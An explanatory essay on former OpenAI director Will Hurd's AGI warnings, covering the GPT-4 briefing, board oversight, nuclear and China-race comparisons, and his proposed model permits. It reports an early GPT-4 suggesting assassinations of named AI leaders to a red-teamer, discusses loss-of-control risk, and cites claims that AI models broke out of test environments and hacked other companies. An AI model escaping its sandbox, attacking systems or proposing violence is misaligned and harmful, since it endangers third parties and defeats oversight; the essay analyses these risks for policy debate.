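# Will Hurd's public warnings about artificial general intelligence

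## Hurd's time on OpenAI's board and what he reported from it

Will Hurd (born 1977) is an American politician and former intelligence officer who sat on the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, from May 2021 to mid-2023. In 2023 and early 2024 he warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and solve many kinds of problems about as well as a person, could transform the world or do harm on the scale of nuclear war. He wanted developers to obtain government permits for powerful models. Hurd has a computer science degree from Texas A&M University. He worked for the CIA for nine years, partly undercover in Pakistan, and represented a Texas border district as a Republican in the House of Representatives from January 2015 to January 2021.

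In Congress, Hurd chaired a subcommittee on information technology and co-wrote a nonbinding 2020 House resolution setting out a national AI strategy. OpenAI (2021) cited that work when it announced his appointment to its board on 3 May 2021, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, praised him for understanding both AI and public policy. Hurd ran for the Republican presidential nomination from 22 June to 9 October 2023. He later became chief strategy officer of CHAOS Industries, a defense technology start-up, according to *Will Hurd*, his profile at the Harry Walker Agency, a speakers' bureau.

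Some details in Hurd's accounts need correcting. In an undated interview with the Harvard Political Review, *National Cybersecurity, AI, and Congress*, he said he left Congress and joined OpenAI in November 2022, but that was the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. He also said there that he held the first hearing on AI in 2015, and elsewhere he has called his hearings the first in the history of Congress. Axios corrected the claim, noting that Hurd's hearing, in 2018, was the first in the House and that the Senate had held one in 2016. Hurd says he left OpenAI's board on 1 June 2023, three weeks before he declared for president. The press reported his departure in July, and on 13 July Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023) counted him as the third director to leave that year.

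His main statements on AGI are these:

- 24 January 2023, revised 7 January 2024: Hurd's *What Does AI Stand For?* (2023), on his own website
- Undated: Hurd's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence*, a policy page on the same site
- 30 January 2024: an essay in Politico Magazine
- 30 January 2024: POLITICO Tech's *Will Hurd on his time at Open AI* (2024), a podcast episode
- Undated, after he left the board: the Harvard Political Review interview

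### AGI, alignment and the job of the board

Nobody has settled what counts as AGI, and Hurd has used several definitions. In his 2023 explainer, he wrote that AGI could understand, learn and apply knowledge in various domains "much like a human". Further down the same page, he described it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. He also gave "artificial super intelligence" as another name for it. OpenAI's definition has varied too. The Washington Examiner quoted it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", while The Express Tribune's *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* gave the version about economically valuable tasks. Matching an ordinary person at most things is a lower standard than outperforming people at most paid work, because people tend to do for a living what they have trained to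 do well.

Hurd describes alignment as making sure that AI follows human intention. In an outline of how it builds its models, OpenAI (2023) placed most of this work after the main training run. One technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. Whose intention should count is a separate problem. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur, tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI months before the model's release in March 2023. OpenAI had trained this version to be "purely helpful". As Labenz recounts in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he posed as an anti-AI radical, and the model, doing what its user asked, suggested assassinating leaders of the field, by name.

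OpenAI's board had unusual responsibility for such matters. The company began as a nonprofit and later added a profit-making arm with capped returns to raise more money. It kept the nonprofit in control because, according to a speaker on Tech Policy Press, the founders did not want to give up their original idea. The directors therefore had a duty to the mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and not to shareholders. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified about nonprofit boards in May 2026 as a paid expert for Elon Musk, who was suing Altman and OpenAI for abandoning that mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported his view that such a board oversees the officers, and that choosing and judging the chief executive is one of its most important duties. Because OpenAI's directors did not run the company themselves, they depended heavily on what the chief executive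 told them.

### The GPT-4 briefing

Hurd's fullest account of his time on OpenAI's board is his Politico Magazine essay. He wrote that a briefing on the model now called GPT-4 had "freaked" him out, which had happened only once before in his more than two decades of national security work. According to The Hill's *Hurd says he was 'freaked out' by briefing while on OpenAI board*, he described the model as "the first step in the process" of achieving AGI.

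There is good evidence about GPT-4, the model that alarmed Hurd. Labenz received access in August 2022 and within hours was calling it "a paradigm shifting technology". He then spent two months testing it, by his own account for 80 hours a week. He concluded that GPT-4 approached expert performance on many routine tasks but did not produce original discoveries, and that OpenAI was not close to having it under control. He still supported its release because he expected it to do far more good than harm. OpenAI's staff seemed less impressed. They told him that earlier models had not been strong enough to break through and that they were unsure about this one. Given Labenz's reaction, Hurd's was not eccentric, but two months of testing is much better evidence of what GPT-4 could do than a briefing is.

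GPT-4's published results were mixed. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the model scored in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. On a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. But GPT-4 solved only 3 of 45 hard programming problems, ranked below the fifth percentile in competitive coding, and sometimes invented facts. It also did not learn from experience, which is a large gap if AGI has to be able to learn.

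Hurd called GPT-4 only a step toward AGI, so its failures in 2023 do not refute him. The word "first" is loose, since GPT-4 followed several earlier models in the same series. His main claim is that this line of models leads to AGI, and later events bear on that. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when its president, Greg Brockman, discussed it in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. The release set off a dispute over whether AGI had arrived, which is hard to settle because the definitions above differ. Astra can fairly be counted as AGI if the term means roughly human ability across many kinds of problem, but people can reasonably disagree if it means a system that outdoes people at most paid work on its own. Google DeepMind had proposed five levels of AGI in 2023, which avoids the yes-or-no question but leaves open which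 level should count as AGI.

Either way, the "first step" claim looks stronger than it did when Hurd published it. Three and a half years after GPT-4, a later OpenAI model in the same series was good enough for people to argue seriously about whether it was AGI. That supports his view of where the technology was heading, but it does not show that GPT-4 had made this clear to anyone present at the time. It also has little bearing on his comparison of AGI's dangers with nuclear war.

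### "Mathematical certainty"

Hurd also wrote that OpenAI's engineers had shown the board future advances with "mathematical certainty". There is real mathematics that could lie behind the phrase. Developers measure a language model's progress in training by its loss, a number for how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better, and loss falls along a smooth curve as developers put more computing power into training. OpenAI wrote the curve for GPT-4 as

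L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power used for training, and c is the part of the loss that more computing power cannot remove. Engineers estimate a, b and c from small models. The exponent b is negative. If it were −0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in computing power would cut the remaining removable loss by about 11%. OpenAI fitted its curve to much smaller models, some of which had used about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It made its forecast shortly after the GPT-4 training run began, and the final loss was very close to the forecast.

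This result is impressive, but a director wants to know what the model will be able to do, which is hard to infer from its loss. OpenAI partly addressed this by forecasting GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of problems that involve writing short Python programs. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and made a forecast for each group. Most of the forecasts were good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

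The method only works on problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because an engineer can't fit a trend when every score is zero. It therefore can't forecast an ability that small models lack entirely, which is the kind most likely to alarm a board. OpenAI wrote that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict", and gave the example of a task on which models had been getting worse with size until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the fact that a model's score depends on how much probability it gives to the incorrect options as well as to the right one.

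Altman was more careful than Hurd on this point. Asked in November 2023 about the next model, GPT-5, he told the Financial Times, in a remark Labenz quotes, "I can't tell you exactly what it's going to do that GPT-4 didn't." If Hurd saw curves of the kind OpenAI published, the engineers had good reason to tell him that more computing power would lower the loss if the trend held. But they could not have used those curves to predict which new abilities would appear or when a model would amount to AGI, and nothing OpenAI has published justifies the phrase "mathematical certainty."

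### What the directors knew

According to Hurd's essay, most of the board's discussion concerned safety and alignment. Other directors have said that management did not keep the board informed. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, joined in late 2021 and served alongside Hurd for about a year and a half. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said in an interview that Hetzner covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). Hurd was a director when ChatGPT launched.

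The Musk trial brought further evidence. Toner repeated in a deposition that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch through social media, as the Daily Journal (2026) reported. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Neither witness is neutral, since Toner later voted to fire Altman, and Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him. But their accounts agree, and OpenAI's reply to Toner in 2024 did not refute the claim. Directors who had joined after the crisis answered that ChatGPT was a research project built on GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months. That may explain why nobody thought to tell the board.

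Local News Matters (2026) reported Toner's testimony that the board did not know beforehand about the release of "ChatGPT-4". If she meant that directors had never heard of GPT-4, she would be contradicting both Hurd and Labenz, who describe directors seeing it early. But no product was called "ChatGPT-4", and the reporter most likely conflated ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the passage should not count against Hurd's account of the briefing.

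Labenz dealt with OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2022, while Hurd was a member. He had been testing GPT-4 and was worried by what he found, but OpenAI staff would not tell him whether the company had set conditions for releasing it. Friends in AI safety research advised him to approach the board. The director he reached was not Hurd, since Labenz refers to the director as "her". She had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was strong, but she had not used it and was confident she could get access on request. Labenz could not believe this, since he had been using the model for two months as a customer. OpenAI then removed him from the testing program for talking to outsiders, and the director wrote that she would take the matter up internally.

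This account and Hurd's are more consistent than they first appear. In both, directors learned about GPT-4 through a presentation, a briefing in one case and a demonstration in the other. People inside the company chose what to show and say. A director could come away frightened, or merely impressed, without having tried the model.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, describes a meeting in the winter of 2022, when Hurd was on the board. Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Hurd's account and Toner's can both be true, since directors may well have spent most of their time on safety, as he remembers, while working from incomplete or mistaken information about it. His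 recollection is evidence of what the board cared about, but weak evidence that it was able to supervise the work. Directors who stayed longer had more information about that.

### The firing of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days he was back as chief executive. Toner and two other directors left the board. Hurd had left the board more than five months before the firing, so he had no vote and no inside view of the decision.

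The former directors' stated complaint was about honesty. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), Toner denied the common assumption at the time that the quarrel was about dangerous technology. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a podcast that covers AI risk, observed that basically every party rejected the idea that a specific disagreement over safety had caused it. Tasha McCauley, who had joined the board in 2018, testified in 2026 that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice reported. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said Altman had sometimes deceived her, although she had wanted him to stay. Asked on the stand whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

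Some of the disputed statements, however, were about safety procedures. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in the month of the firing without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, its joint committee with Microsoft. Toner testified that Altman had told the directors no review was needed.

In his January 2024 essay, Hurd criticized the system more than the people. He wrote that the governance of this technology "can't be left to the whims of a few people", and that the moment was "not just about a company's internal politics" but a reason to put guardrails in place. The phrase about whims could apply equally to Altman or to the directors who fired him, and Hurd did not accuse Altman of anything. He had reasons to be gentle. He told the Harvard Political Review that he and Altman were friends before he joined the board, and in the same interview he called the people at OpenAI "really thoughtful,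 smart people".

The friendship gives some reason to discount his picture of a well-run, safety-minded board. It is a weaker reason to doubt his conclusion that companies should not govern AGI alone, since acting on that conclusion would limit a friend's business. Toner and McCauley, who had lost their trust in Altman, reached much the same conclusion, writing in The Economist in May 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives."

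## The comparison with nuclear technology and the rivalry with China

Hurd's case for outside control of AGI depends on how much he thinks the technology could change the world. In his website explainer, he wrote that within our lifetimes AI will have changed the world "more significantly and faster" than any technology since the discovery of electricity. He may have written that sentence when the page first appeared in January 2023 or when he revised it over the following year. The revisions added at least a picture made with DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator released after the page first appeared.

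Taken literally, the claim ranks AI above nuclear technology, since physicists discovered fission only in 1938, but it covers every kind of change, good and bad. Hurd expected AGI to wipe out many jobs, "white collar, blue collar and no collar", and to make a few AI tycoons very rich. He also expected it to create new kinds of work and make life much easier in the long term. Many researchers would go at least as far. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

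Nobody can check the "within our lifetimes" prediction yet. Hurd was more specific on the PBS program Firing Line on 11 August 2023, when he said AI would "upend every single industry" in two or three years, not ten. The third year ended in August 2026. Software fits the prediction well, and Rendall and colleagues describe AI coding agents as crucial to AI engineering itself. But the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) noted in June 2026 that the unemployment people feared had "yet to materialize" and doubted that it necessarily would. Hurd was right about the direction of change, but AI had not upended every industry as soon as he predicted.

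### Fission

Hurd has made three comparisons with nuclear technology, and each can be right or wrong independently of the others. The most hopeful is in his undated interview with the Harvard Political Review, where he likened AGI to nuclear fission. The transcript is garbled, with "Nuclear fission control" supplying clean energy in one sentence and weapons "that can destroy the world" in the next. He almost certainly said "controlled" the first time and "uncontrolled" the second. If so, the comparison assumes that one capability can produce both the benefit and the disaster, and that control decides which we get.

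Control has an exact meaning in nuclear fission. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Physicists use k for the average number of further fissions each fission causes, so one fission leads to k^n fissions after n rounds. Reactor operators hold k at 1 to keep the power steady, while bomb designers want k as far above 1 as possible. If k were 2, about 80 rounds would split a kilogram of uranium-235 in roughly a millionth of a second. Engineers can calculate k from the material and its arrangement before they build anything. AI developers have no such number for safety, and OpenAI's loss curves for GPT-4 did not measure whether people could control the model.

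Hurd's version also conflates two kinds of failure. A nuclear bomb is designed to explode, usually with uranium enriched far beyond what a power plant needs. At Chernobyl, operators lost control of a reactor, and the result was a disaster but not a nuclear explosion. The counterparts for AGI are misuse, where somebody deliberately uses the system to do harm, and loss of control, where the system pursues something nobody intended. Keeping AGI away from hostile governments helps prevent misuse but not loss of control, which could happen to even the most careful and well-meaning developer. Hurd worries about both, but his remarks on alignment concern loss of control and his remarks on China mostly concern misuse.

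The next difficulty with the comparison is materials. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defend it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. In their view, a government that restricts chips therefore restricts capability. This argument has some merit. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), advanced chips and nuclear material are both expensive, countable and produced through a concentrated supply chain, which gives governments a few natural places to intervene.

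The nuclear comparison fits the training of a model well but fits what comes afterward poorly. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, which a thief can copy repeatedly, while plutonium cannot be copied. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) makes the same contrast between fission's rare materials and models that spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than its developer needed to train it. AGI also has no known equivalent of critical mass, so a government that counts chips cannot say how many are too many.

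The most common objection to nuclear comparisons is that AI has many uses and a nuclear weapon has one. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that critics repeatedly raise this objection. It is weaker against Hurd's comparison than against others, because he compares AI to nuclear fission, which also has peaceful uses. He argues on his website that nuclear power must be part of America's energy supply, and praises the reactors that provide about a fifth of its electricity. Hurd sees fission as a dangerous technology that people have learned to run well, so the comparison is more reassuring from him than it would be from an anti-nuclear campaigner.

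### Nuclear war

Hurd's nuclear comparison in his Politico Magazine essay of 30 January 2024 is much darker. In a passage that The Hill quoted, he wrote that unchecked AGI could have consequences "as impactful and irreversible as those of nuclear war". For this to be true, AGI must be capable of enormous damage that nobody can undo, but such damage need not be likely. Hurd also qualified the claim with "if unchecked" and "could".

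Eight months earlier, in May 2023, researchers and company heads, including Sam Altman, had said something similar in a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They called reducing that risk "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war," as quoted in The New Atlantis. Hurd was still on OpenAI's board that month. The signers' claim differed slightly from his, since they mentioned extinction outright and put AI on a list of priorities, while he compared the size and permanence of the harm. The New Atlantis also cites a 2022 survey in which experts gave a median probability of 10% that people's inability to control future AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The experts were guessing about something without precedent, but a 10% guess from people in the field is enough to take the comparison seriously.

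A critic quoted in Noema's *An 'Oppenheimer Moment' For The Progenitors Of AI* denied that existential risk from superintelligent AI belongs among global priorities with nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). He thinks such talk could slow AI adoption and weaken America's competitive position. It could also slow sales of Nvidia's chips, so his confidence is weak evidence without a supporting argument.

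The better objection to the comparison is that there is less evidence for the danger from AGI. Two bombs destroyed two cities in 1945, and governments have since built arsenals that inspectors can count. People can describe how a nuclear war would start and whom it would kill. An AGI catastrophe has never happened, and accounts of how one might happen are contested. So Hurd can compare the severity of the two dangers, but he can't claim to be as certain about AGI as we are about nuclear weapons.

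However, a lack of precedent doesn't make a warning wrong. The physicist Leó Szilárd foresaw the atomic bomb before anyone had built one and tried to prevent a nuclear catastrophe, partly by persuading colleagues to keep fission research secret. Hatz reports that one study found his efforts had limited or ambiguous success.

Apart from Hurd's comparison between the two technologies, AI might itself bring about a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues describe several routes. Faster warfare leaves leaders less time to decide, so a weaker state might hand launch decisions to a machine, as the Soviet "dead hand" system partly did. A government might also fear that a rival's AI could find its submarines and mobile missiles, or build a missile defense with no gaps. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such efforts even if they used superintelligence, AI far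 beyond human ability. Even if he is right, a government that believed the threat could still fire early in a crisis. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, also includes debate over whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance at all or mainly give destructive abilities to more actors.

### The arms race

In his third comparison, also in the 2024 essay, Hurd wrote that the AGI race, like the nuclear arms race, has bad actors, including America's adversaries, "moving forward without ethical or human considerations". This is right only if rivals are seriously pursuing AGI and taking less care than Americans do.

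Both parts are open to doubt. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argued that Beijing's strategy favors long-term development, and that it is Silicon Valley that is pursuing superintelligence. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". As for care, Hurd had sat on the board of OpenAI, an American developer whose directors said they learned of ChatGPT's release from social media.

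The comparison also leaves out the mutual fear that made the nuclear arms race so hard to stop. The United States was in the race too, and had the bomb first. Each side armed because it feared the other, and each new weapon gave the other side more to fear. Scholars call this a security dilemma, and even decent governments can fall into one. Trying to beat the other side is a natural response to bad actors, but it makes mutual fear worse, so governments in a security dilemma need to reassure each other or agree on limits.

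Hatz found that scholars mostly avoid calling the whole AI competition an arms race because so much of the technology is civilian, though they accept that there can be an arms race in military AI. Rivals also find AI harder to count than missiles, so each could believe it was ahead or about to fall fatally behind.

Nuclear deterrence may not work for AGI either. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a version in which states' ability to sabotage rivals' AI facilities deters those rivals from seeking dominance through superintelligence. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, counters that nuclear weapons made war irrational, but that AGI has "no such safety valve". The threat of retaliation may not deter a government that believes losing the race means losing its sovereignty.

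Hatz argues that nuclear comparisons can be useful even when they aren't close. People can still learn from a policy that worked for uranium but would fail for software, Hatz says, and the radical proposals of the 1940s make today's radical proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defense of the scholars, who spell out the differences, but it helps Hurd less, because his remarks are only a sentence or two long and he used them mainly to convey how much was at stake.

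### The "Cold War with China"

Hurd made his case about China more fully in his campaign plan, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence*, which Axios covered on 20 September 2023 in *First AI plan in Republican primary*. He described a technology "Cold War" between the United States and China whose victor "will shape global markets and norms for the rest of this century". He wanted the military and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced AI quickly. He also proposed sharing more information with allies, developing better ways to assess foreign AI, and strictly controlling exports of sensitive AI technology. The plan combined these measures with rules on ethics, bias and privacy, according to Nextgov's *GOP presidential hopeful Hurd campaigns on AI policy* (2023).

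Hurd's plan refers to "powerful AI models" and does not mention AGI, and his concrete worries about China mostly did not concern AGI either. In the explainer he feared that Beijing would use data from TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, to train algorithms that spread propaganda. On Firing Line he listed AI as one of five technologies in which China sought to lead, along with 5G, quantum computing, hypersonics and synthetic biology. An authoritarian government, he said, can push everything in one direction and "get somewhere first". This is a contest over wealth and influence that would exist even without the idea of AGI. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* criticizes a more extreme position than the one in Hurd's plan, the belief that there is one decisive race to AGI and that it calls for maximum speed.

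Export controls bear on both the rivalry with China and the nuclear comparison. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration acted partly because it believed the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Hurd did not say in the plan whether "sensitive AI technology" meant chips, models or expertise. The distinction matters because customs officers can stop chips much more easily than model weights or ideas. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that key AI ideas would leak even from a laboratory guarded like Los Alamos. Export controls can probably slow a rival's training, but a country should not count on them to preserve a long lead.

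Hurd's combination of allies, export limits and domestic rules resembles Cullen O'Keefe's later proposal, "Chips for Peace" (2024), which Hatz describes. O'Keefe took the name from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Under his plan, participating countries would regulate the most capable AI at home and jointly withhold essential inputs from countries that did not join. They would also share AI's benefits widely, whereas Hurd did not propose sharing them with countries outside the alliance.

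That omission has a nuclear precedent in the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one explanation in Hatz's review is that Moscow saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded later, once both superpowers were vulnerable and each had an interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. China would probably reject an AI arrangement that offered it only exclusion, as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan.

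### Winning and being careful

Hurd wanted America to win but also to proceed carefully. In the Harvard interview he said that AGI has to be developed "in a thoughtful way", but that "we don't have time to be wringing our hands", because adversaries were using these tools to try to supplant the United States.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest case for speed in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival is at stake. If he is right, a country that falls behind an authoritarian government could stay behind permanently. There is also a safety argument for speed, because a country with a comfortable lead can pause to fix a problem, which it couldn't do if it were level with its rival. Officials share the worry about China, though not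 necessarily the whole argument. In June 2026, according to Senator Jim Banks's office, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, answer that racing is not in the racer's interest. It raises the risk of catastrophe and makes safety research less likely to succeed, and the winner may not dominate the loser. In a later paper with Rendall, they add that the United States might lose the race. Robert Wright (2023) had objected to the Cold War frame before Hurd's campaign began. In *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution*, he called a cold war between the two AI superpowers "a recipe for apocalypse".

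A rough sum shows where the two sides part. Suppose haste raises America's chance of reaching AGI first by p, and raises the chance of losing control of it by q. Let D be the harm if China gets there first and L the harm if people lose control. Haste is worthwhile only if

pD > qL

If L were ten times as bad as D, a 20-point improvement in the chance of winning would justify at most 2 extra points of risk. Nobody knows the real figures, but the case for racing requires D to be very large, so a lead must be decisive and lasting. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had estimated that China was only three to six months behind. A writer for the Council on Foreign Relations questions whether such a lead would be decisive, asking what could happen in six months to put the winner in a categorically different position. Six months might be enough if AI can improve itself very quickly,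 but otherwise winning matters less and the risk of losing control remains.

The case against racing is therefore stronger for AGI in particular, because winning helps only if the winner can control what it has built, and haste makes that less likely. The case is weaker if China does begin to race, since one country's restraint would then slow only that country. In one model of technology races that Hatz describes, even investment in safety can increase the danger, by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

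Mark Beall told a House committee in June 2025 that America is in two races with China, one for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage and an unprecedented one toward superintelligence (Beall, 2025). Given this distinction, Hurd could want to win the first race and hold back in the second without contradicting himself. Getting AI into government offices faster does not require building AGI faster. Senator Mark Warner takes a similar position in remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, saying that America must win but not with "no guardrails at all".

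The two races use the same chips, engineers and often models, so an advance that improves intelligence analysis may also be a step toward AGI, and a company that slows down for safety may lose customers. Hurd did not say in the plan which aim should take priority when they conflict.

### Fear of a tool

Hurd sometimes spoke about AI in milder terms than his comparison with nuclear war would suggest. Valley News (2023) reported that at Dartmouth College in July 2023 he said "We should be afraid of this", then added, "But it's going to be a tool". He compared AI to the internet. He had already been through the GPT-4 briefing that alarmed him, so the milder tone can't be explained by his not having seen it yet.

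Part of the explanation is that he was talking about AI at Dartmouth and AGI in Politico. A person can think that today's systems resemble the internet and that a future one could resemble a nuclear bomb. He also doesn't use "tool" to mean something harmless, since he applied the word to AGI in the Harvard interview, just after the fission comparison. But calling AGI a tool implies that it will do what its user wants, and the people most worried about AGI fear that it won't.

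His ranking of threats is harder to reconcile with the essay. When the Harvard interviewer asked about the most pressing technological threats to the United States, Hurd named quantum computing. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects banking and communications, and he complained that the country had not prepared by adopting stronger methods. "Pressing" refers to urgency, so he could consistently put quantum computing first and still think AGI could eventually do more damage. On Firing Line, however, he was asked for the most severe national security threat, not the most urgent, and he named the Chinese government. He did not retract the nuclear comparison in either answer, but AGI was evidently not the first danger that came to his mind.

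Hurd was talking about other things by 12 May 2025, when he joined the Council on Foreign Relations panel *National Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as chief strategy officer of the defense company CHAOS Industries. Nuclear technology came up only as a source of electricity for AI. Asked about the greatest risks, he considered only the next couple of years and named autonomous warfare and cyberattacks. He said a $20,000 drone could destroy a $6 million radar. If he could enact one policy instantly, he would give each government agency a powerful AI model that outsiders could not access. He also described how AI could cut a CIA officer's review of old files from more than a week to minutes.

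Other panelists raised concerns about AI that Hurd did not take up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, recommended a series of debates on whether AI could destroy humanity and called for a much larger government institute to test advanced models. Adam Segal, a cybersecurity specialist at the council, warned that uncertainty over who was winning might tempt a country to act rashly. Hurd's closing advice to the audience about AI was to "use it."

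On the panel, his latest known public statement on AI, Hurd did not repeat the warning from his Politico essay fifteen months earlier that AGI could do harm on the scale of nuclear war. This is weak evidence that he changed his mind about AGI. The subject was national security, the moderator had asked the other panelists about immediate risks, and Hurd, as an executive at a defense company, had commercial reasons to talk about drones. Some of his views were also not new, since he had already wanted the government to use more AI in 2023.

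## The permits, liability and other rules he proposed

Hurd wanted developers to need a permit for powerful AI models, just as a company needs one "to build a nuclear power plant or a parking lot". He first proposed this in the campaign plan that Axios covered on 20 September 2023, when no other Republican candidate had released an AI plan. His January 2024 essay in Politico Magazine, *I Was on the Board of OpenAI*, repeated the plan's rules for industry in nearly the same words and explained how the permit would work.

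Under the plan, AI developers would also get no exemptions from existing law, and creators would be paid when AI-generated content used their work. Hurd also wanted middle schools to teach coding, federal agencies to use AI to serve the public better, and border agents to use it to monitor the whole border. He opened with the claim that AI "threatens 85 million jobs worldwide". That number matches a 2020 World Economic Forum forecast that a shift toward machines would displace 85 million jobs by 2025, but Hurd left out the 97 million jobs the forecast expected the shift to create.

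### The safety permit

In the essay, Hurd proposed that the White House first define "really powerful AI". A developer whose model met the definition would have to apply to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and get a permit before releasing it to the public. Hurd wanted the definition to depend mainly on a model's autonomy and whether its decisions seriously affect people's rights, safety or privacy. He also wanted attention to systems that process a lot of sensitive personal data or that people could easily put to harmful use.

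These criteria would not reliably identify the models that worried him. A fairly simple program that decides by itself who gets a mortgage would meet several of the criteria. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it mostly answered questions in a chat window, so it would have scored low on autonomy and might have qualified only because people could misuse it.

NIST was also an unusual choice, because it writes technical standards and has no general power to keep a product off the market. Congress would have to give it that power, but Hurd addressed his proposal to the White House. NIST would also need many more testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a later proposal for checks before release, which it says would bind only "in proportion to" the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's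 AI testing center within NIST.

Hurd's two comparisons, to a parking lot and a nuclear reactor, suggest very different permits. A town can approve a parking lot by checking the plans against existing rules, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took nearly four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In an undated interview with the Harvard Political Review, Hurd asked for a quick process, triggered when a developer introduces a model into society and not during training, which is closer to the parking lot permit. A power company needs approval before it builds a reactor, since the reactor can do harm before the company sells any electricity from it.

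A listener at a 2023 campaign event thought Hurd wanted licenses to train or operate large models, and Nextgov described a permit for language models "to operate in select fields". Hurd's own words support neither version of the proposal. He didn't say whether a developer would need a new permit after updating a model, or whether the rule would cover foreign models that Americans can download.

The timing of Hurd's permit rule matters most, because a developer needs a permit only before it releases a model. Suppose that in January a developer finishes training a model that can break into well-defended computer networks. It runs thousands of copies internally to write code and do research, and plans to apply for a permit in July. If some of the copies attack another company in March, the developer has not violated the rule, because it has not released the model. It would not have to apply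 at all if it kept the model internal.

By late 2026 this had already happened. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies' own models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

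Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's board with Hurd, drew a different conclusion. In a May 2026 article that the advocacy group Encode reposted, she said that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. She argued that extra barriers to release would not help with those risks, and would prolong the period when a developer is using a model that outside experts cannot study. She preferred to give regulators early access and an advisory role. This is a serious objection to Hurd's version of the permit, but requiring approval before internal use would answer much of it.

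### Biden's executive order

President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, after Hurd's campaign plan but before his essay. Hurd wrote that the order "missed the mark" on permits. He joked that it told developers doing something interesting in AI to "let Uncle Sam know".

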